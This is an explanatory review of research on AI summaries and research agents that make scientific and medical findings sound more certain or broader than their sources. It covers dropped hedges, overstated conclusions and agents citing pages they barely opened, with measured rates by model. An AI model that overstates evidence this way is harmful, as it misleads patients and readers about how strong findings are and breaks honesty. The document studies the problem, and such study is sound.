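# AI systems that remove uncertainty from scientific findings, and their effect on what the public believes

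## What it means to strip uncertainty, and how belief accuracy is measured

Certainty inflation means rewriting a claim so that it sounds more certain than its source. Chatbots and AI-written summaries do this to scientific findings. For example, a paper's finding that a drug "may reduce" heart attacks becomes "reduces" in the summary. The worry is that readers will become surer than the evidence allows and that, with enough readers, public belief about health and science will become less accurate. Researchers can measure each of these steps, and any one can happen without leading to the next.

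In a paper on statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, a scientist might write "the study suggests that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events". "The study suggests" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain. A reader may infer from it that some evidence supports the claim but later work could overturn it. The past tense, as in "statins reduced the risk", describes what happened to the people in one trial and leaves open what the drug would do for anyone else. Without the hedge or the past tense, the sentence becomes "statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events". This is a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "most", and a reader may well take it to apply to everybody.

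Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how people interpret these wordings. They put 18 findings from psychology and medicine, including the statin one, into all three forms and collected ratings on five-point scales from 432 people and 100 chatbot runs. Compared with the generics, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 of a point lower on how broadly the finding applies, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. On credibility, the past-tense versions scored 0.05 higher than the generics and the hedged versions 0.14 lower, so both wordings narrowed the claim, but only hedging made it less believable. These differences are small, and the credibility ratings don't measure how probable people thought the findings were.

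People also judge some hedges to be more suitable than others. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording best fits a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests". Few liked "might", and one participant complained that a "might" conclusion "doesn't need any study at all".

A caveat is a separate statement of a finding's limits, such as "the trial enrolled only men under 60". Removing a caveat or changing the past tense to the present makes a claim broader, whereas removing a hedge such as "may" makes it sound more certain. A summary overgeneralizes when its conclusion is broader than the one in its source, even if it keeps every hedge. For example, "Statins may reduce risk in adults" is too broad a conclusion to draw from a trial of middle-aged men.

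### Three kinds of uncertainty in a chatbot's answer

Uncertainty in the evidence matters most here. For example, statins either prevent heart attacks or they do not, and the doubt comes from the limits of what researchers have studied. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from uncertainty about the future, which chance makes unavoidable. An evidential hedge is a hedge about the strength of the research.

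Medicine has a formal code for expressing uncertainty about evidence. Systematic reviews, which pool all the studies on a question, often use a grading system called GRADE. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes its four levels of certainty (high, moderate, low and very low). Reviewers judge the evidence on risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) matches wording to the levels, with "X reduces the outcome" for high-certainty evidence, "X probably reduces" for moderate, and "X may reduce" for low. A rewrite that drops the "may" therefore raises the stated certainty by two levels, from low to high.

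Outside that system, hedging follows much looser rules. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to code research abstracts and found that, in most fields, nearly all of them contain hedges. If so, a reader can learn little from a hedge about how strong the finding is, and some of the hedges that an AI summary drops may have been written out of habit.

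A model's doubt about its own answer is different from uncertainty about a scientific finding. "I'm not certain I have the name of that trial right" expresses doubt about the model's recall, not about the strength of the trial. A model can also be rightly confident that the evidence for a supplement is weak. Models are poor at expressing doubt about their own answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges carried some information, but not enough to separate good answers from bad. Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

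The remaining kind is the safety disclaimer, such as "Talk to your doctor before changing your medication." This is advice about what to do, and it would be equally sensible after a claim with excellent evidence. An answer can therefore present a shaky finding as settled and still look careful because it ends with a disclaimer. A simple count of cautious phrases in chatbot answers would not distinguish between these kinds.

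A fact-check also does not catch certainty inflation. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a review on waiving fees for cataract surgery. Uptake was 1.94 times as high where the fee was waived, but the evidence was of low certainty, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.31. The statement "Waiving fees increases uptake" has the right direction and may well be true, but a reader would not learn from it how unsure the reviewers were. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out to be true. In the paper's example, a radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the feature to the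 disease outright. The patient may have had the disease, but the radiologist had not concluded that.

### Language models and preference training

A language model is a program that generates text one fragment at a time, using probabilities for what comes next learned from a very large body of writing. This procedure links how confident a sentence sounds to the strength of the research behind it only to the extent that the two went together in the training text.

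Developers then adjust the model with preference data, records of which answers people chose or how they rated them. They commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick the more confident of two answers, this step will favor confident answers whether or not the evidence supports them.

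Models differ in which wording they choose. Peters and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5, given the same options as the human participants, picked the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek mostly chose as the humans did, picking "this study suggests" in 56% of its runs.

### Scoring a belief

Belief accuracy is how closely the probability a person assigns to a claim matches the probability the evidence supports. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes Brier as the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Under his rule, people get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

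The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a person believes a claim with probability p. If the claim is true the penalty is (1 − p)², and if it is false the penalty is p². Let q be the probability that the claim is true. The expected penalty is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the state of the evidence, so the wording of a summary can't reduce it. The avoidable part is (p − q)², the squared distance between the belief and what the evidence supports. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) notes that a belief that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the value of q. Because the distance is squared, doubling the error quadruples the amount added.

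Take a claim with q = 0.60. The beliefs in the table are invented for illustration.

| Belief (p) | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2425 | 0.0025 |
| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.3025 | 0.0625 |
| 0.35 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.3025 | 0.0625 |
| 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2425 | 0.0025 |

Suppose a reader would believe the claim at 0.65 after reading the hedged text and at 0.85 after reading the version without the hedge. The extra 20 points make the avoidable penalty 25 times larger. But the claim is true 60% of the time, and in those cases the overconfident reader gets the better (lower) score, 0.0225 against 0.1225. A few cases in which the confident summary turned out right therefore don't show that removing the hedge is harmless, because the harm appears only in the average over many claims.

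If the same firm wording raises a skeptic's belief by the same 20 points, from 0.35 to 0.55, that belief becomes more accurate. In general, if a belief starts at a distance e from q (negative when it is too low) and the wording raises it by d, the avoidable penalty changes by d² + 2ed. With d = 0.20, the inflated wording improves the accuracy of any belief that starts more than 10 points too low. This seriously complicates the view that stripping hedges always harms the public, since Peters and colleagues found that hedges lower credibility, and some readers of carefully hedged text may believe it too little.

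The choice of score also affects how heavily false certainty is penalized. The logarithmic score, another rule that rewards honesty, gives a penalty of −log p when a claim proves true, where p is the probability the person assigned to it. When the claim proves false, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so anyone who thinks complete certainty is the main danger would find it too lenient. Neither score accounts for stakes, so a mistaken belief about chocolate is penalized as much as an equally confident one about chemotherapy.

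The true probability, q, is harder to measure. Hoessly points out that nobody can observe it for an individual case; only the average over many cases can be checked. Even the "irreducible" term depends on what people know, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows formally, and a good new trial would change it. For medical claims, evidence grades offer a rough guide. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) graded 160 bodies of evidence and checked whether their estimates remained stable as new studies arrived. Experts had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable, but only 71 to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. They had expected stability in at most 33% of the lowest-grade estimates, but found it in 54% on the strictest definition. The grades separated stable from unstable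 estimates only slightly better than chance.

Those results rest on 17 high-grade and 24 lowest-grade cases, and a stable estimate can still be wrong if every study shares the same bias. But if stability is at all a sign of accuracy, both the real difference between "may reduce" and "reduces" and the harm from confusing them are smaller than the official wording implies.

### From a text to public belief

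Getting from a dropped "may" to the accuracy of public belief takes five quantities:

- how many people ask an AI system about health or science;
- how often the answer expresses more certainty than its source;
- how far the added certainty moves a reader's belief;
- whether the shift lasts;
- what the person would have read instead.

The first four roughly multiply together, so if any of them is near zero, the total is small even when the others look alarming. The fifth is a comparison, and it can cancel much of their combined effect.

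Counting people is the easiest part, but a count of all users is too coarse. It includes people who are not exposed to findings stripped of uncertainty, such as someone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email or asks a health question with a well-established answer.

A measure of how often AI systems overstate certainty must subtract the cases where they understate it, which is called certainty deflation. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. When it was asked only to polish the same paragraphs, its versions contained no more unsupported qualifications than the originals. People asking about their health rarely request text that can withstand peer review, so this is weak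 evidence about ordinary chatbot answers, but it does show that the direction of the distortion depends on the request.

Measuring the effect on readers requires more than the average shift in belief, because the penalty is squared and depends on where each person starts. Readers' responses also depend on how doubt is expressed. In an experiment with 1,122 participants, van der Bles and colleagues found that a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in a figure by three-quarters of a standard deviation, while a numerical range made no significant difference.

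Few experiments test people after they stop using the AI. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) did so with 300 novices who judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. One group practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate but expressed less certainty than that accuracy justified. Another practiced with a version whose expressed certainty matched its accuracy. In a later test without the AI, calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041 in the group that had used the cautious version and did not improve in the other. So an AI's expressed certainty can affect people's judgments after they stop using it. However, judging cells is a skill, and memory of a claim about statins may fade differently.

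Without a chatbot, people would often read a news story instead, and journalists drop hedges too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that human writers inflate around 30% of findings in the media. For these readers, the chatbot's effect is only the difference between its exaggeration and the journalist's. Someone who would otherwise have read the paper loses more of the original uncertainty, although papers are changing too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after chatbots arrived. For someone who would have read nothing, the comparison is with their existing beliefs, which may have been further from the evidence than the chatbot's overconfident version.

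## Comparisons of AI text with its sources

Researchers have compared AI text with its sources and counted how often the AI text contained a stronger claim. Their rates range from about 1% of sentences to 93% of conclusions, largely because some studies count broader conclusions and others more certain wording.

### Broader conclusions

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of abstracts from 200 papers in leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 600 were summaries of full-length reports of clinical studies.

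They looked for three changes: from a statement about particular people to a generic one, from a past-tense result to a present-tense one, and from a description to a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers wrote that a procedure for severe artery disease in the legs "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, this became "a safe and effective treatment option". Coders classed a text as broad if its conclusions contained at least one generic statement, present-tense result, or recommendation.

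Of the 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 were already broad by this standard. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the number of broad texts rose to 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3 70B. Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20, which gives overgeneralization rates of 26%, 45% and 69%. Across all the prompts, these three models' rates ranged from 26% to 73%. Claude models did much better. Claude 2 produced 19 broad summaries, one fewer than among the abstracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31. Newer models were often worse than older ones. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 30% for GPT-4 Turbo and 45% for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5.

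These rates measure how often claims were broadened, not how often they became more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often kept hedges such as "suggests" and "may". Some changes were also slight. In one of their examples, an abstract's statement that bariatric surgery "was associated with" less cancer became "is associated with". In a more important case, a trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the 26 weeks. Peters and colleagues found that models rate scientific generics higher than lay readers and experts do, which may partly explain why models produce so many.

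Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all ten models, so the rates for particular products are out of date. The wide gap between models is more likely to still hold.

### More certain wording

Belem and colleagues measured certainty directly, using mostly newer models. They gave a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, a source text and its AI rewrite, labeled only A and B, and asked which one conveyed the main finding with more certainty. The five possible answers ran from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. They tested each pair twice, in opposite orders, and treated contradictory answers as ties. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which the judge found even a slight difference, in either direction.

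A group of 129 people rated a set of 240 pairs as a check on the judge. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's ratings. The judge is therefore at least as good as one person at a task on which people often disagree. That is good enough for averages over hundreds of sentences, but not for judging any single sentence.

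Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence findings from research papers, once as a paraphrase and once in the style of *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Depending on the model, the level of certainty changed in 37.5 to 64% of the paraphrased findings, although a paraphrase should preserve it. It changed in 44.3 to 75.3% of the newspaper versions and in 12.5 to 38.3% of the rewrites across the two radiology tasks.

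Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, changed "may be" to "is" when paraphrasing one paper's statement that the happiness from having a child may be strongest the first time. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the research findings. On the radiology sentences, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

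The high distortion rates depend on counting slight differences. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge rated one text clearly more certain, distortion in the newspaper task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Increases in certainty still outnumbered decreases for four of the five models. This stricter count is probably better for predicting effects on readers, since a difference too small to be rated clear is unlikely to change anyone's belief much.

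Models might raise certainty more often than they lower it simply because a cautious sentence has more room to become certain than a confident one does. To test this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of the least and most certain findings. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain findings, but lowered it in only 20 to 50% of the most certain. Shortening also explains part of the effect, because hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in roughly half of the newspaper rewrites that differed from the source by at most one word.

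Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase each of 500 abstracts or summarize its main findings. The abstracts were from 2020, before chatbots could have helped write them. The judge then matched each claim with its counterpart in the AI version. The share of claims that became more certain ranged from 11.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) to 22.7% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. In whole radiology reports, only 1.4 to 3.3% of sentences became more certain. The abstract results are the most useful here because they come closest to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot about a paper usually want a summary rather than one rewritten sentence. However, they are less certain than the single-sentence results because the researchers did not validate this version of the judge against human raters.

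Larger models did not reliably do better. The table compares a small model with the largest one that Belem and colleagues tested from the same developer, showing the percentage of texts that became more certain and the percentage that became less certain.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
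| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Whether AI makes findings sound more or less certain depends on the model and the task. In the newspaper task, GPT-5.4 made findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made half of the findings it rewrote more certain. On radiology sentences, all six models tended to increase certainty.

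Text may also pass through more than one AI tool before anybody reads it. To simulate this, Belem and colleagues had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, for five rounds in total. For research findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. Radiology sentences kept changing in later rounds, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the share that were more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges per word as the research findings, so each round had more hedges to weaken.

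### Research agents and the newest models

Many people now use AI systems that search the web and write a report with citations. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven of these systems, some built on newer models than those in the table. For each conclusion in a report, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

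OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 had the lowest rates, with 23 to 32% of conclusions scoring 3 or more, depending on the set of questions. The rate was 45 to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46 to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 85 to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe cases, scoring 4 or more, made up 1 to 4% of conclusions for the two GPT systems and 22 to 35% for Gemini. The order has changed since 2025, when Claude models stayed closest to their sources and ChatGPT-4o was among the worst.

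According to one report, a method for training AI on data from separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of mismatched data, but the cited papers showed only that the method reduces it. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising tended to lead to such conclusions, because they encourage the system to choose one and omit the qualifications.

These rates are far above the 11 to 23% for summaries of abstracts, but the test is much harder. A conclusion has to hold up against everything in the cited documents, including whatever an agent found by searching for objections. Human reviewers might also do badly on it, but Singha Roy and colleagues compared the systems only with one another. The judge's scores are also rough. A person who rescored a sample of claims agreed with 62% of the judge's ratings of 3 or more. The examples in the paper come mostly from machine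 learning, so the rates for health questions could be different.

The agents also read very little of what they cited. GPT Luna opened only 19% of its cited pages and otherwise relied on search-result snippets, typically under 600 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Papers often state a study's limits deep in the text, where an agent that relies on snippets is likely to miss them.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. In its September 2026 round, which covered 185 reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score, 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the answer is correct with how much of the review's conclusion it covers. The best score when the benchmark first appeared was 0.337, so the newest models are improving at getting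 the facts right. However, the benchmark doesn't measure hedging separately, and a low score could result from missing or wrong facts as easily as from overstated ones.

### Human writers

To compare AI with journalists, Belem and colleagues ran their judge on real news sentences about the same 397 findings. Certainty had shifted in 23.9% of the news sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% of the AI rewrites in newspaper style.

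The journalists probably did better partly because of how the sentences were selected. The findings came from a dataset in which people had rated how closely each news sentence matched the paper, and Belem and colleagues kept only the pairs that averaged at least 4 out of 5. A news sentence that badly distorted its finding would probably have scored lower and been excluded, whereas the AI rewrites were not filtered this way. The journalists also had different aims and more context, since the model was given only a single sentence and a short instruction. Belem and colleagues treat the figure only as a rough check on magnitude.

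However, models that worked from whole abstracts inflated only 11 to 23% of claims, below the older estimate of around 30% for human writers. The studies behind that estimate used different definitions and raters, so these figures can't establish whether models or human writers inflate claims more often.

Peters and Chin-Yee made a better-controlled comparison, against a higher human standard. For 100 clinical articles, they compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

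An odds ratio of 4.85 can correspond to a much smaller ratio between percentages. If 40% of the expert summaries were broad, for example, about 76% of the AI summaries would be, which is less than twice as many. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts. It still shows that the AI products of early 2025 were less careful than specialists writing for colleagues. But without AI, most people would have read something by a journalist or a press office, and none of these studies gave journalists and models the same findings and instructions.

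### Prompts and temperature

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, across the models the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. They also told models to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, which made no significant difference overall. The table gives overgeneralization rates on the medical abstracts, in percent.

| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
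|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Only Claude improved when asked to avoid inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the other models may have responded something like people who think of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they have not tested this. The prompt also had no instruction about the scope of conclusions, and most people would not call it an inaccuracy to change "reduced" to "reduces". That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why results got worse.

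More specific instructions have worked better. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their prompts one at a time, first to keep the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally to preserve the certainty of the original. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in newspaper rewrites. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so the bias toward greater certainty remained. It nearly disappeared only when the prompt mentioned certainty.

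Even then, about 40% of the rewrites shifted, now about equally in both directions. Public belief might then not drift toward overconfidence on average, but errors in either direction could still make individual readers' beliefs less accurate.

Research agents improved most when they had both good instructions and the full documents. Singha Roy and colleagues told GPT Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 to match their claims to the evidence, and separately gave them the full text of every document the models had cited. For Sonnet, the instructions alone cut the share of materially overstated conclusions from 61 to 44%, the documents alone cut it to 51%, and the two together cut it to 25%. With both, Luna's share fell from 29 to 12%. The improved reports were 30 to 40% longer, which is a drawback for a company whose users want short answers.

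Evidence conflicts on whether a lower temperature makes AI text more faithful to its sources. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each fragment of text, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7, and they recommend zero for important work. Belem and colleagues found that distortion of certainty was 9 to 20% higher at zero than at their usual, more random setting, and that most of the additional shifts were towards greater certainty.

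Both results can be right, because the two teams measured different things. If a source says a drug "may reduce" heart attacks, the rewrite "the drug reduced heart attacks in this trial" is narrower but also more certain, so it would count as an improvement in the first study and a distortion in the second. The tasks differed too. A temperature of zero removes the less likely wordings but doesn't make a model careful. In a summary of a medical abstract, the most probable wording may stay close to the abstract's past-tense result. In a newspaper rewrite, it may be something like "Researchers have discovered", which sounds more certain than the source. This explanation is conjecture, because neither team ran the other's test and they used largely different models. The question matters mainly to developers, as many chatbot apps don't let users change the temperature.

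### Overstatement in the sources

All these comparisons use the source as the standard, but a summary can match its source perfectly and still mislead if the source's claims are stronger than the evidence supports.

Medical abstracts often remove uncertainty through spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In one trial of a breast cancer drug, the hazard ratio for the disease getting worse was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the trial had not shown that the drug was better than the alternative. The abstract described the drug as "at least as effective". In a neutral version that earlier researchers had written for an experiment, the drug "was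 not more effective".

Yun and colleagues took 30 such pairs of abstracts on cancer trials and had 22 models rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than 0.71 points, the increase among human experts in the earlier experiment. The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a fifth-grade reading level. Three models rated the benefit described in these summaries, and their scores were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin.

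The size of that last effect is doubtful, because the summaries were rated by models instead of people, and those models are themselves easily swayed by spin. But the result does indicate that the spin survived the rewriting. Inability to recognize spin doesn't fully explain the failure. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, although the average for all 22 models was only 67%. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

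Even without spin, an abstract may be a poor guide to how sure the authors are. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to rate how strongly different sections of papers in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, all outside the humanities and general social science, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually weigh the limits of their work. An AI system blocked by a paywall may see only the abstract's stronger version of the claim. The study used one model's ratings and one publisher's journals, and it didn't test whether AI summaries based on abstracts also state claims more strongly. Its results are still consistent with the finding that research agents rarely open the papers they cite.

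Hedging also fell in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" stayed almost exactly as common, according to *SciZoom*. *SciZoom* argues that this pattern fits AI-assisted writing, which would remove caution without adding assertive language. But hedging in the journal *Science* was declining long before chatbots. The study of abstracts and discussion sections cites a count of hedges in 2,652 *Science* articles, which found a fall between 1997 and 2021.

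The decline in hedging is also not universal. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) analyzed about 639,000 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They tested whether the slope of the trend in hedging changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The slope decreased in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology, but increased in medRxiv, the main collection of medical preprints. They did not measure changes in the level of hedging, and they do not claim that chatbots caused the changes in slope. There is therefore no good evidence that AI summaries of health findings now start from less cautious abstracts than they did before 2022.

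## Experiments on readers of hedged and unhedged science claims

Dropping hedges from an AI summary can change readers' beliefs only if readers pay attention to hedges. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people the same science claims in different wordings and comparing their reactions. Readers generally notice when a text expresses uncertainty, but their belief in the claim usually changes little. None of the experiments in this section presented a chatbot as the author.

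### Three wordings of the same finding

The experiment by Peters and colleagues most closely resembles what happens when a summary drops a hedge, because its versions of each finding differed by only a few words. It used 18 conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Each person rated all 18, six written as generics, six in the past tense and six with hedges. Four of the hedged conclusions began with "the study suggests that" and two used "might".

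On average, both hedges and the past tense narrowed a claim, but hedges lowered its credibility while the past tense slightly raised it. People were slightly less inclined to read more about a finding, share it or use it in their own thinking if it was hedged (0.07 points lower on the five-point scale) or in the past tense (0.05 points lower).

However, these averages combine 192 laypeople, who had at most a bachelor's degree, with 240 people who had graduate or professional degrees and 100 chatbot runs. The table separates the main groups. Its first two columns of figures compare each group's ratings of generics with laypeople's. The last two give estimates of how far each group's breadth rating moved when the wording changed, based on the average effects, the published differences between groups and the group sizes.

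| Group | Breadth of generics | Credibility of generics | Change in breadth with past tense | Change in breadth with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | baseline | baseline | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.73 | −0.41 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.04 | −0.22 |

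Laypeople rated the claims as applying more broadly than the two groups of specialists did, and the models rated them as broader still. The past tense made a large difference to psychologists' ratings and a modest one to laypeople's. The models gave past-tense and generic claims almost the same ratings, so by those ratings, changing "reduced" to "reduces" in a summary barely changes how broadly the finding applies.

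By the same calculation, hedged claims lost about 0.15 in credibility among laypeople, close to the overall figure of 0.14. The calculation also shows no increase in credibility from the past tense among laypeople, which suggests that the small overall increase came from the specialists. A science writer who switches to the past tense to reassure the general public may therefore gain nothing by it.

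Lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate. The evidence that statins reduce cardiovascular events is strong, so a reader who finds that claim less credible with a "might" in it has probably formed a less accurate belief. Peters and colleagues did not compare the ratings with the strength of the evidence for each finding, so their results show how hedging shifts readers' beliefs but not whether it makes those beliefs more accurate.

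Most participants preferred "this study suggests", in similar proportions at every level of expertise, and one called the generic "overconfident". Yet participants rated hedged claims as less credible. Peters and colleagues think the unpopular "might" versions may be responsible, but they do not report separate ratings for the two kinds of hedge. The preferences and ratings may also be consistent, since people can want a claim worded cautiously and then believe it less because of the caution. ChatGPT-5 most often chose the generic, and its output justified this as the easiest wording for non-experts to use.

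### Belief in the claim and trust in the source

A hedge can affect whether people believe a claim, consider the information reliable, and trust the source. When the evidence is weak, a good hedge should make people less sure of the claim, but it doesn't have to make them trust the source less.

Van der Bles and colleagues measured readers' trust in a figure separately from their trust in the writers who reported it. People read a short text giving an estimate of UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. Some also read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. This statement lowered trust in the figure by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Trust in the writers fell much less, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and in a second experiment it did not fall significantly.

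Numerical ranges lowered trust less. Giving a range lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 of a standard deviation when van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people who read COVID-19 statistics. A range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but had no effect on trust in the source.

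Readers were much less sensitive to the amount of uncertainty than to its presence. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told people that unemployment could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower, or gave them ranges of three different widths. These versions did not differ significantly in how uncertain the number seemed. People trusted the number a little more in the least uncertain version than in the middle one, but their trust in the most uncertain version did not differ significantly from either.

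This is a problem for any system that expresses degrees of certainty through small changes in wording, such as GRADE's "probably reduces" and "may reduce". If readers hardly distinguish "slightly" from "a lot", they are unlikely to notice the intended difference between "probably" and "may". The result also suggests that removing a text's only hedge affects readers more than replacing a strong hedge with a weak one. But each person in the experiment saw only one version and could not know how much uncertainty is normal for unemployment figures. Readers who could compare several claims might do better.

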